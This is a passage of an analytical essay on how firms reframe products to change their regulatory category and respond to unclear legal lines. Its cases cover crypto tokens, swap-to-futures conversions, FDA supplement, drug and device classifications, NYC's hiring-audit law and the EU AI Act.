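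Issuers that raised money directly from investors have a weaker claim that they lacked fair notice. From 2017 the SEC said publicly that such sales could be investment contracts, and the Supreme Court had long told lower courts to look at the "economic realities" of a deal rather than its name. Judge Torres rejected Ripple's fair-notice defence for its institutional sales. The law was less clear about trading between strangers on exchanges. Blockworks' *The SEC has been wrong about 'crypto asset securities' all along* quotes SEC statements from 2017 onwards that described tokens themselves as investment contracts. The agency now separates the token from the promises that come with it.

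An issuer that finishes its network before selling tokens, or really gives up control, makes buyers less dependent on its promises. An issuer that only adds the word "utility" or withholds its business plan is reframing its product. Acting in good faith affects how much blame the issuer deserves, but it is still reframing. No study in this literature counts how many issuers did each, so it is unclear how much of the redesign was reframing.

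### Swaps that became futures

A similar change of category in derivatives, from swaps to futures, involved much less legal doubt. In a swap, two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed price for natural gas against the market price. A futures contract, which is traded on an exchange, can give almost the same exposure. After the Dodd-Frank Act, firms that dealt in more than $8 billion of swaps a year generally had to register as swap dealers, which brought new duties. Futures did not count towards that total.

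On 12 October 2012, firms had to start counting their swap dealing toward the threshold for registering as swap dealers. Three days later IntercontinentalExchange, a large exchange operator, converted its energy swaps into futures, a change that fits the definition of reframing well. Its customers kept essentially the same exposure to energy prices. A clearing house already guaranteed payment between buyers and sellers, so the conversion did not make default less likely. It made customers' collateral slightly less safe, because new CFTC rules protected users of cleared swaps, but not users of futures, from other customers' losses.

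For interest-rate products, the category also affected how much collateral customers had to provide. CFTC rules required enough collateral to cover at least five days of price movements for swaps, but only one day for futures. If daily movements are independent, the five-day requirement is about √5, or 2.2, times as large. Supporters of the lower requirement argued that futures are easier to sell quickly. A customer who moved from a private swap with no clearing house to a future became safer, because they were less exposed to the other party's failure.

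The statute explicitly excluded futures from its definition of a swap, so IntercontinentalExchange could be confident that converting its swaps to futures would work. The conversion is therefore poor evidence that unclear lines cause reframing. IntercontinentalExchange made the change because the two products carried different duties, even though customers could use them in much the same way.

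## Reframing medicines, supplements and health devices

IntercontinentalExchange had to redesign its swaps to change their legal category, but the seller of a health product can sometimes do the same by rewriting a label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medicines, medical devices and most food, must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, but dietary supplements need no such approval. US law defines a drug partly as an article "intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease", so the category depends on what the seller intends the product to do.

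### How words set the category

Lawyers call this purpose the product's *intended use*. FDA regulations let the agency infer it from the seller's statements, the product's design or composition, and how the seller distributes it.

The seller's statements matter most for supplements. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets companies describe how a supplement affects the body's normal structure or functions, as long as they do not claim it treats or prevents a disease. A capsule sold to help maintain already normal cholesterol can be a supplement, but the same capsule sold to lower high cholesterol is an unapproved drug. Intended use also limits what drug companies may say about unapproved uses of approved drugs.

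The milder wording is reframing if people with high cholesterol understand the hint and keep buying the capsule in place of treatment, because only its legal category has changed. The new label has reduced a risk if those people stop substituting the capsule for treatment.

### NMN and the race to market

Some ingredients cannot legally be sold as supplements, whatever the label says. The 1994 law excludes a substance that the FDA has authorised for investigation as a new drug, once substantial clinical trials have begun and their existence is public. The exclusion does not apply if someone marketed the substance as a supplement or food before the authorisation. This "race to market" clause protects companies that pay for drug trials from competitors that would sell the same substance without running trials.

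The clause caused a long dispute over nicotinamide mononucleotide (NMN), a form of vitamin B3 that companies sell as an anti-ageing supplement. In May 2022 the FDA accepted a Chinese supplier's notification about NMN without objection. That November, the FDA (2022) wrote to the same supplier that nobody could sell NMN as a supplement, citing trials of an NMN drug in patients with Covid-19, Alzheimer's disease and Friedreich's ataxia, an inherited nerve disease. Companies had already sold NMN supplements before the FDA authorised drug research, but the agency did not count those sales because the sellers had not filed the required notification.

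The Natural Products Association, a trade group, petitioned the FDA and then sued it in August 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *The National Products Association Challenges FDA’s Interpretation* (2024). In September 2025 the agency reversed itself and held that earlier sales of nicotinamide mononucleotide (NMN) counted even if they had been unlawful, according to Venable's *FDA Declares Nicotinamide Mononucleotide Is a Dietary Supplement* (2025). The FDA had changed NMN's category twice in less than three and a half years, although neither the substance nor the statute had changed.

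Niagen Bioscience, which sells a rival patented form of vitamin B3, had decided not to invest in NMN because the rules barred it. The company sued the FDA in February 2026, and the agency replied that Niagen lacked standing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anti-Aging Supplement Company’s Suit Lacks Standing, FDA Says* (2026). A federal judge has since let the case proceed, as Masterson (2026) reported in *Niagen lawsuit challenges FDA’s reversal on NMN, with broader DSHEA implications*. Niagen has an interest in keeping competitors off the market, but if the FDA's current interpretation is right, the company gave up a lawful product by following the agency's earlier position.

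The new reading also encourages firms to sell early, because a firm that does so can secure an ingredient's status as a supplement for everyone, even without notifying the FDA. If a firm instead studies the ingredient as a drug before anyone has sold it, it may close the supplement market to all firms, including itself. A court could still decide that only lawful sales count, which Venable considers a real risk because the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. The FDA has not issued guidance on which trials are "substantial". Sellers of NMN must still meet the notification requirement.

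Sometimes the agency leaves an ingredient in the more strictly regulated category but does not fully enforce the rules that follow. The FDA (2022) confirmed that the law excludes N-acetyl-L-cysteine, another popular ingredient, from the definition of a supplement. It later announced that it would not enforce that exclusion against certain products.

### "Personalised" copies of weight-loss drugs

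Compounding pharmacies mix medicines for particular patients, for example by leaving out an ingredient that causes an allergy. The FDA does not review these medicines for safety, effectiveness or quality before patients receive them. Foley's *FDA Clarifies Policies for Pharmacy Compounders of GLP-1 Products* explains that the law therefore restricts compounding a drug that is "essentially a copy" of one already on the market. An exception for drugs in shortage allowed pharmacies to sell large quantities of compounded GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite. These include semaglutide, the active ingredient in Novo Nordisk's Wegovy, and tirzepatide.

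When supplies of GLP-1 drugs recovered, sellers of compounded versions needed another reason why their products were not copies. The statute "does not really define" what counts as a copy, according to FDA Law Blog's *The Government's Warning Shot?* (2026). FDA guidance from 2018 allows an ordinary pharmacy to make a near-copy if the prescriber documents that the difference matters for the patient. Many companies so argued that tailored doses made their versions legal, as Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reports.

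The telehealth company Hims & Hers presented its compounded semaglutide as a "personalized medication", and on 5 February 2026 it announced a pill as an alternative to Novo Nordisk's. Mass marketing makes the claim of personalization harder to defend, according to JD Supra's *FDA Tightens the Belt on GLP-1 Compounding, Escalating Threat of Enforcement*. On 6 February, the FDA announced that it would restrict the supply of GLP-1 ingredients for compounding, according to McDermott's *FDA's Makary declares upcoming crackdown on GLP-1 claims, importation*.

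The FDA sent warning letters in September 2025, another 30 after the Hims & Hers launch, and 25 more in June 2026. In the letters from early 2026, it objected to websites that presented compounded drugs as effectively the same as approved ones, and to private labels that could mislead patients about who had made the drug. Venable's *FDA’s Latest GLP 1 Crackdown* (2026) notes that the agency did not address whether the products were "essentially a copy". A company contradicts itself if it tells patients its drug is equivalent to Wegovy but argues to regulators that it is different. The FDA could act on that contradiction by pursuing the advertising, without defining what counts as a copy.

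The FDA came closer to defining a copy in April 2026, when it discussed semaglutide mixed with additives. According to the National Law Review, this suggests that the agency may treat many such mixtures as copies unless there is a strong clinical reason for the individual patient. The FDA also repeated that it does not intend to act against a pharmacy that fills no more than four prescriptions a month for a copied product. A pharmacy can check that number itself, but the limit is too low to be of much use to a national telehealth business.

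Copies of semaglutide are the clearest case of reframing among these health products. Sellers change the dose slightly or add a vitamin, and most patients get a drug whose quality the FDA has not reviewed. It is less clear that vague wording caused this behaviour. Branded semaglutide had been listed at $1,349 a month, so there was a large market for cheaper versions under any definition. A US government website now offers the branded injections for $199 to $349, according to Pharmacy Times (2026), so demand for copies may fall even if the definition stays vague.

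### Wellness devices and WHOOP

Software that helps people maintain a healthy lifestyle is not a medical device under US law if it is "unrelated to the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, prevention, or treatment" of disease. The FDA also does not enforce device requirements for other low-risk "general wellness" products. Makers of wearable sensors therefore have reason to describe a measurement as information about sleep or fitness rather than about disease, and makers of AI health chatbots face a similar choice.

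WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, offers Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimates users' blood pressure daily. The company told the FDA that the feature was for wellness, not diagnosis. The FDA rejected this argument in a July *Warning Letter* (2025). It said that blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, regardless of how the company describes the feature. The agency also relied on the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge for displaying readings, and on the company's phrase "medical-grade health & performance insights". It gave little weight to WHOOP's disclaimers because some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

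The FDA's medical concern was that someone with high blood pressure, which often causes no symptoms, might see a falsely low reading, delay treatment and later have a stroke or heart failure. The agency listed product seizure, injunction and civil penalties as possible regulatory actions. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that WHOOP refused to switch the feature off.

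In January 2026 the FDA changed its policy so that sensors that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation without piercing the skin can count as general wellness products. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) lists conditions, including that the readings serve only wellness purposes, pose no safety risk and do not replace an authorised medical device. In June the agency closed the WHOOP case. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) cites the new policy and changes that WHOOP made to the feature and its labelling.

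The guidance is an enforcement policy under which the FDA does not examine whether a low-risk wellness product is legally a device. The closeout letter covers only the modified feature, so a later redesign could reopen the question. WHOOP says it trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions and checked the results against clinical readings, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. It also says the FDA never questioned its accuracy. But the FDA did not say when it closed the case that it had verified the readings, and its letter did not describe the changes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the letter whether WHOOP made the feature safer or mainly changed how it talks about the feature.

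### EpiPen and the price of a category

A drug's category can also determine how much its maker owes the government. Manufacturers pay rebates to Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In the 2010s the basic rebate on most brand-name drugs was at least 23.1% of the average price, and makers owed more if they had raised the price faster than inflation. The rebate on generic drugs was 13%, and their makers owed nothing extra for such price increases until 2017.

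EpiPen injects adrenaline to treat severe allergic reactions. The FDA had approved it as a new drug, but its seller, Mylan, reported it to Medicaid as a generic. According to the US Department of Justice, Mylan raised the price by about 400% between 2010 and 2016 while paying the 13% rebate for generics.

Suppose a drug's price rises from $100 to $500 when inflation alone would have raised it to $110. The generic rebate is 13% of $500, or $65. The brand-name rebate is 23.1% of $500, or $115.50, plus the $390 difference between $500 and $110. That totals $505.50, but the law at the time capped the rebate at the full price, so the maker would owe $500 and Medicaid would in effect get the drug for free.

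Mylan agreed in 2017 to pay $465 million to settle the government's claims, without admitting liability. It had argued that the classification followed longstanding federal guidance and predated its purchase of the product. The health department's inspector general estimated that Medicaid might have overpaid by as much as $1.27 billion over ten years. If that figure is right, the settlement recovered little more than a third of the overpayment and would not deter a firm that expected to keep the rest.

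Patients received the same injector under either classification, so the public budget bore the loss. Like the conversion of swaps into futures, the case is weak evidence about unclear categories, because Mylan could check which type of FDA approval the injector had.

### Genus and the line between drugs and devices

Genus Medical Technologies sells barium sulfate, which patients take before a scan so that doctors can see their organs more clearly. The product seemed to fit the legal definitions of both a drug and a medical device, and Genus asked the courts to choose between them. Both definitions cover products intended to diagnose or treat disease, but a device cannot depend on being metabolised to achieve its main purpose. The drug definition has no such limit, so almost every device could also count as a drug.

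From 2017 the FDA regulated Genus's product as a drug, although it acknowledged that the product appeared to meet the definition of a device. It claimed it could choose either category whenever a product met both definitions. Genus said clearing the product as a device would cost about $60,000 and approval as a drug about $500,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Genus Scores Win in FDA Battle Over Classification of Product* (2021).

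In April 2021 a federal appeals court ruled for Genus, reasoning that Congress had matched the rules for devices to their risks and that the FDA could not undo this by calling a device a drug (*Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, 2021, summarised by Justia). By August the agency was preparing to move some products from the drug category to the device category (Craven, 2021, *After court defeat, FDA shifts to regulating some drugs as devices*).

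Genus relied on how its product worked, without reframing its purpose or changing its design. Its case also shows how unclear law can favour firms that can afford a dispute. Washington Legal Foundation's *D.C. Circuit Corrects FDA’s Abuse of Discretion in Drug vs. Device Determination* (2021), which sides with the company, argues that drug status often keeps small businesses out of the market, especially if they had planned on device status. A small firm that could not pay for several years of uncertainty might have dropped the product, and no court would then have ruled that the FDA was wrong.

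### The delay for the first device of its kind

Even when a product's category is clear, a firm may not know what evidence the regulator will want. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, measured how much this uncertainty slows new medical devices. The study covers 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, whose makers applied for FDA approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow product codes, and Stern compared the first device in each code with the next one whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the first. The comparison controlled for differences between firms, medical specialties and years, and for priority review.

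Pioneer devices spent 7.2 months, or about 34%, longer in review. Among 693 new drugs, by contrast, earlier entrants had slightly shorter reviews. Stern attributes the difference partly to the more settled procedures for drugs, which usually go through the same three phases of trials. Device makers may submit many kinds of study and often learn what the FDA considers sufficient only after applying.

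Stern tested whether unfamiliar technology explained the delay by grouping heart devices by function, so that a new design of stent, a tube that holds an artery open, counted as familiar even if the FDA had given it a new code. Being the first device with a given function made no statistically significant difference once Stern accounted for the product code, but being the first in a new code still added 5.3 to 7.2 months.

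Stern then studied what happened when the FDA published its criteria for evaluating particular types of heart device, using 49 applications from before the guidance and 15 from after it. Review times fell by about 6.1 months, or 41%, compared with similar devices for which the FDA had published no guidance. Other methods gave reductions of 8 to 10 months. This is unusually direct evidence that clearer requirements help firms, because the devices stayed in the same high-risk category. But 15 applications is a small sample, and the FDA chose which devices to write guidance for. It may have chosen those it already understood well, whose reviews were going to get faster anyway.

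The delay also seems to affect who innovates. Stern estimates that it costs a pioneer at least $6.7 million in tied-up capital, about 7% of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Depending on the definition, small private firms made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of later entrants. The difference was only marginally significant under two of the three definitions and not significant under the third.

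A firm in this position has a reason to describe its product as a variant of an existing one. The FDA clears many devices because they are similar enough to devices it has already cleared. Congress meant this route for moderate-risk products, but some high-risk ones have used it, and Stern notes criticism that the FDA allows it too freely. The route avoids repeating studies whose answers are already known, but if the maker has exaggerated the similarity, the new features are first tested when patients use the device.

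### When a lighter category is safe

Patients lose protection when a product avoids a stricter regulatory category in which review would have revealed a danger they cannot detect themselves. Someone who injects compounded semaglutide cannot tell whether it is sterile or correctly dosed, so avoiding FDA review removes a useful check. A wristband that miscounts steps poses little danger, and requiring approval would mostly raise its price.

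Lighter regulation need not cause more harm if regulators choose the products carefully. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied types of medical device for which the FDA relaxed its rules. Innovation and market entry increased, but severe adverse events did not. These events declined for mature technologies and where makers faced greater legal liability, which suggests that standards and lawsuits can partly replace review before sale. The finding is encouraging for harmless products, but it does not show that reframing is safe, because the FDA relaxed the rules for whole types of device, whereas a firm that rewrites its own label chooses the category that suits it.

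A wearable that estimates blood pressure is riskier than a step counter but less risky than an injection. Suppose 100,000 people wear a band that estimates blood pressure, and 30,000 of them have high blood pressure. If the band reads normal for 10% of those 30,000, it falsely reassures 3,000 people. If 5% of them then put off a check-up, 150 people are worse off. The band correctly warns the other 27,000, and if 2% of them had not known and now seek treatment, 540 people are better off. But if the band misses half of all cases, the same assumptions leave 750 people worse off and 300 better off. Whether the more lightly regulated category is safe for the band therefore depends on its error rate, and a maker seeking device clearance would have to submit that kind of evidence.

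## Testing, recording and publishing less

A firm that keeps a wearable sensor in the lightly regulated wellness category does not have to send the regulator its error rate. The firm may also have a reason not to measure it, because a bad result could be used against the firm later. Laws that require firms to disclose what they know also give them a reason to test less when a result can move a product into a more heavily regulated category.

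### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell model firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. Consumers buy less of a product they think is harmful, but they cannot tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has bad results or no results.

Let π(h) be a firm's profit when consumers believe the harm is h. If the law requires firms to disclose what they find, a test is worth

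E[π(h)] − π(E(h))

which is the firm's average profit once the true harm is public, minus its profit when consumers expect average harm. If disclosure is voluntary, the test is worth

∫₀ᴺ [π(h) − π(N)] f(h) dh

where N is the harm consumers expect from a silent firm and f(h) is the likelihood of each level of harm. The integral stops at N because a firm with a worse result keeps quiet. Polinsky and Shavell prove that testing is always worth more to the firm when disclosure is voluntary. The firm can hide a bad result, and it also has more to gain by testing because consumers are suspicious of firms that say nothing.

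Suppose a product is equally likely to cause no harm or a harm of 8, and profit is (10 − h)²/4, where h is the harm consumers expect. Under mandatory disclosure, an untested firm earns 9, because consumers expect a harm of 4. A firm that tests earns 25 if the product is harmless and 1 if it is harmful. Its average profit is 13, so the test is worth 4. If disclosure is voluntary and half of all firms test, consumers expect a harm of about 5.3 from a silent firm, which earns about 5.4. The test is then worth about 9.8, because it raises profit from 5.4 to 25 half the time and leaves it unchanged otherwise. If testing costs 6 for half the firms and 15 for the others, half will test when disclosure is voluntary and none will when it is mandatory.

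In this example, the duty to disclose leaves the public with no results. Without it, a quarter of firms publish good results, but another quarter know their product is harmful and sell it anyway. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on the numbers.

When some firms don't know how harmful their products are, a firm with bad results can stay silent without giving itself away, because consumers can't tell it from a firm with no results. If every firm knew its own product's harm, consumers would assume the worst of any that stayed silent. The safest of the silent firms would then disclose, and this would repeat until almost every firm had done so.

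A government could avoid the problem by requiring the right tests, but testing rules tend to be narrow. US rules, for example, required makers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Liability can also help. If a firm must compensate customers for all harm, even when it was careful, customers no longer need to know the risk, and the firm has the same incentive to test under either disclosure rule.

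A regulatory category makes a bad test result more expensive. Suppose a test costs 1 and has a 0.3 chance of revealing a danger, which the firm can then repair, saving 10 in later damages. The test is worth 2 on average. If the firm must report the danger, and the report puts the product in a category whose duties cost 50, testing loses the firm 13 on average. If the law also required the test, but regulators caught only one untested product in ten, the fine would have to exceed 130 to make testing worthwhile.

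A sharp line could also discourage testing, since firms want to avoid the duties themselves. But it gives them a reason to test too, because a good result proves that the product is outside the category. When the line is unclear, a good result is weaker evidence of that, and a middling one may be enough to make the firm subject to the duties.

### When reporting oneself pays

Some firms already know they have broken a rule. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that a violator reports itself when

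r ≤ p × s

r is the sanction for firms that confess, p is the chance that the authorities examine a firm that stays silent, and s is the sanction if they catch it. If the chance of being caught is one in five and the fine is 100, a firm confesses when r is 20 or less. This scheme deters as much harm as one without self-reporting and costs less to run, because the authorities don't have to investigate firms that have confessed.

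In the model, a violator knows that it has broken the rule, and confessing has no consequences beyond r. But a firm near an unclear line may think there is only an even chance that the rule covers it, which halves the expected sanction for silence. If its report could help someone else sue, confessing costs more than r.

### Local Law 144

Both problems affect New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing on 5 July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates before using the tool.

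Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 compare how often a hiring tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, gives an example in which a tool advances 48% of men and 47% of women, so women have an "impact ratio" of 0.47/0.48, or about 0.98. Under a US convention called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination that should be investigated. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the department's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" gives white candidates a ratio of 0.58, and an employer could publish that result and comply fully with the law.

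The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The department's rule recognises three ways for a tool to do this:

- The employer relies only on the tool's output, such as a score or ranking.
- The employer considers other criteria but gives the output more weight than any of them.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a human decision.

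Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the software as well as on what it does. Suppose an employer gives a résumé score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a writing test 25%. The law covers the score. If the employer cuts the score's weight to 35% and raises the writing test's to 30%, the score no longer outweighs the interview and the law doesn't cover it, although the software is the same and most candidates would get the same result. Gibson Dunn (2023) read the rule as apparently allowing employers to skip the audit in such cases. Many employers will find it harder to tell whether the law covers them, because a recruiter who glances at a ranking before reading applications gives it no definite weight.

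The fines are small. According to the text of the law on intro.nyc, an employer owes up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2022) reported that the city's schedule set the first penalty at $375, the second at $1,350 and later ones at $1,500. An employer fined $1,500 every day for a year would owe $547,500. The law does not specify whether violations accrue per tool, per applicant or per job posting, so the maximum is uncertain.

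### Null compliance

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers responded to the law in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. With some help from the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

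The study could not establish whether the roughly 95% of employers that published nothing had broken the law. An employer decides for itself whether its software is covered, and if it decides the software is not, it has nothing to publish. *Null compliance* means that outsiders cannot tell whether a firm that published nothing broke the law or was never covered by it. The study lists seven possible causes, which have different legal consequences.

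| Why no audit or notice is visible | Would this break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that its tool is covered but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if the tool is in use |
| It has an audit but withholds it to limit legal risk | Yes |
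| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |

When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City in order to comply, although the law would have let it keep the tool if it paid for an audit. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its software was not covered. Some websites told applicants that the company did not rely "solely" on automated tools, but that does not exempt a company, because the law can cover a tool that is not the only factor.

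### Audits that employers kept private

The published results were remarkably good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *Null Compliance* also describes an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in the city, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

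Polinsky and Shavell expect this pattern when disclosure is voluntary. Local Law 144 makes disclosure compulsory, but an employer with a bad audit can withhold it and appear to use no covered tool. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has compared the published audits with the unpublished ones. Employers with fairer tools may simply have been more willing to commission an audit.

Publishing an audit with poor results could cost an employer much more than breaking Local Law 144. A low impact ratio does not prove discrimination, but rejected applicants or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could use it in a case against the employer, and the city offers no safe harbour against such claims. Suppose an employer sees a 1% chance that the city will fine it the full $547,500 for withholding an audit, and believes that publishing would add one percentage point to its risk of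 a $2 million discrimination claim. The expected cost is then about $5,500 for withholding the audit and $20,000 for publishing it. This does not meet Kaplow and Shavell's condition for self-reporting, and the employer's lawyers may advise it not to publish.

The case therefore tests how employers respond to an unclear line when the penalty for being on the wrong side is light. Light fines should lead to under-compliance, and the limited evidence available to researchers is consistent with that. But under the law, the published information could itself have serious consequences for employers, which gives them a reason to withhold audits even when they know their tools are covered. We cannot tell from the low number of postings how much the unclear line, the light fines and the risk of publishing each mattered.

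Connecticut has tried to encourage testing. A state law taking effect in October 2027 requires employers to tell people about AI tools used in employment decisions but does not require audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to test, though less than a safe harbour would.

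### The Comptroller's audit

Weak enforcement is another explanation for the silence. The New York State Comptroller documented it in a December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller to the hotline was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

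The city took its 32 companies from published lists of the small group of employers that had already posted audits, so its review could find faults in those audits but could not identify employers that had failed to post a required one. The 17 possible breaches are therefore weak evidence about null compliance.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators nobody had complained about. Complaints are a poor guide to compliance with this law, because rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them.

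*Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so and rarely did. The department does have some general powers. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, which could reveal how an employer weighs a score. It also describes a commissioner with a larger budget and staff and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. If the department starts examining employers that have posted nothing, and the rule's wording stays the same, a rise in postings would suggest that weak enforcement, more than unclear wording, had kept the number low.

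### What drug companies say and leave out

American drug companies face much larger penalties over what they disclose. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA has not approved, called an off-label use. If the manufacturer promotes that use, the FDA can treat the promotion as evidence of a new intended use, for which the drug is unapproved or improperly labelled. The label lists every approved use, so it is clear which uses are off-label. It is less clear when a company's sharing of scientific findings counts as promotion.

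The US Department of Justice settled such cases with Pfizer for $2.3 billion in 2009, mostly over the painkiller Bextra, and with GlaxoSmithKline for $3 billion in 2012. GlaxoSmithKline's settlement covered the antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin, the diabetes drug Avandia and several other matters. Sales of those three drugs over the relevant years totaled about $28 billion, based on figures in the *New York Times*, so even this payment was only about a tenth of revenue.

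Some of this conduct breached fairly clear duties, which goes well beyond caution about an unclear line. According to the Department of Justice, GlaxoSmithKline helped publish a journal article reporting that Paxil worked for depressed patients under 18, when the trial had failed to show this. The department also said the company withheld data from two other trials in which Paxil had failed, and did not give the FDA certain safety data on Avandia.

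Lawsuits over Neurontin, an epilepsy drug that its makers promoted for pain, migraine and psychiatric conditions, gave researchers access to internal company documents. *Outcome Reporting in Industry-Sponsored Trials of Gabapentin for Off-Label Use* (Vedula, Bero and colleagues, 2009) compared those documents with the published literature. The companies had published 12 of 20 trials, and in eight of those the main outcome in the article differed from the one in the original plan. Choosing the main outcome after seeing the data can make a failed trial look successful.

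Companies also hid bad results for approved uses, where the off-label rules were irrelevant. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) traced 74 trials that companies had registered with the FDA. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that suggested success. The companies had an ordinary commercial reason to keep bad results from doctors. They were not hiding them to avoid a regulatory category, since the FDA had seen all of the results.

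The off-label rules may have a stronger effect on which trials companies run. Suppose a drug earns 100 a year from an unapproved use. A trial is equally likely to succeed, raising that to 150, or fail, cutting it to 20 if doctors learn of the failure. Average earnings with the trial would be 85, so the company is better off without it. If the company could hide a failure, it would still earn 100 after one, and the average would be 125. It would then run any such trial that cost less than 25. Since 2007, federal law has required companies to post the results of many trials publicly. This makes failures harder to hide but, by Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, also makes some trials less attractive.

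Caution about promotion can also keep sound information from doctors. To reduce that risk, the FDA issued final guidance in January 2025 on what companies may tell health professionals about unapproved uses of their products. If a company shares scientifically sound studies, says clearly that the FDA has not approved the use and keeps the material separate from its advertising, the agency does not intend to treat the communication alone as evidence of a new intended use. The guidance does not bind the FDA or the courts. It gives firms more room to publish favourable evidence but does not require them to publish unfavourable results.

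### Privacy notices after the GDPR

Heavy penalties and vague terms do not always make firms disclose less. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people how they use personal data, and almost every commercial website handles some. A site's operator gains nothing by omitting the privacy notice, because the omission does not make the site look exempt and any visitor can see the breach.

Notices therefore became more common. Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2019) tracked 6,579 popular websites across the EU in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*. By the time the law took effect in May 2018, 84.5% had a privacy policy, and most sites that already had one updated it around that date. About 62% showed a cookie notice, 16 percentage points more than in January. The average policy grew from about 3,000 words in March 2018 to about 3,600 in late May.

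It is less certain that the notices became clearer, although the GDPR requires concise information in plain language. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) compared 6,278 policies from before and after the law. Later versions covered more of the required topics, and 470 people recruited online found the later versions on EU websites better presented. The policies also became more specific on average, but many covered a topic only by describing it more vaguely, and many still left out required information.

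These companies had the opposite incentive to New York's employers. Leaving something out of a privacy notice could lead to a fine, while adding an extra paragraph carried almost no risk, much as a bank risks little by filing an unnecessary suspicious-activity report. A company unsure whether it will share data with partners can write that it "may" do so, which protects the company without telling readers what it does. Longer notices may therefore be a mild form of over-compliance, though policies had been growing longer for years before the GDPR.

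## Where AI law draws its lines and how clear they are

New York City's hiring law covers one use of AI and carries small fines. The EU's AI Act covers AI in general and allows fines on the scale of the GDPR's. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the developers of the most powerful models. All of these laws draw some lines clearly and leave others unclear.

The most burdensome part of the AI Act, its rules for "high-risk" systems, does not apply yet. These rules, which include requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, were to begin in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks. The bans on certain practices and the rules for general-purpose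 models, such as those behind chatbots, already apply.

The table grades the main lines as they stood in December 2026.

| Line | What decides it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| EU: "AI system" | Whether software "infers" its outputs | Sharp for chatbots, unclear for statistical software |
| EU: banned practices | Nine descriptions of conduct | Mostly unclear |
| EU: high-risk uses | A list of uses and a test for safety components | Closed list with some unclear entries |
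| EU: exception for minor roles | Whether the system materially influences decisions | Unclear |
| EU: "systemic risk" model | More than 10^25 training operations | Sharp, but open to challenge |
| EU: provider by modification | One-third of the original training compute | Sharp if the original figure is known |
| EU: research exemption | Whether the model is on the market or in service | Unclear for internal use and escapes |
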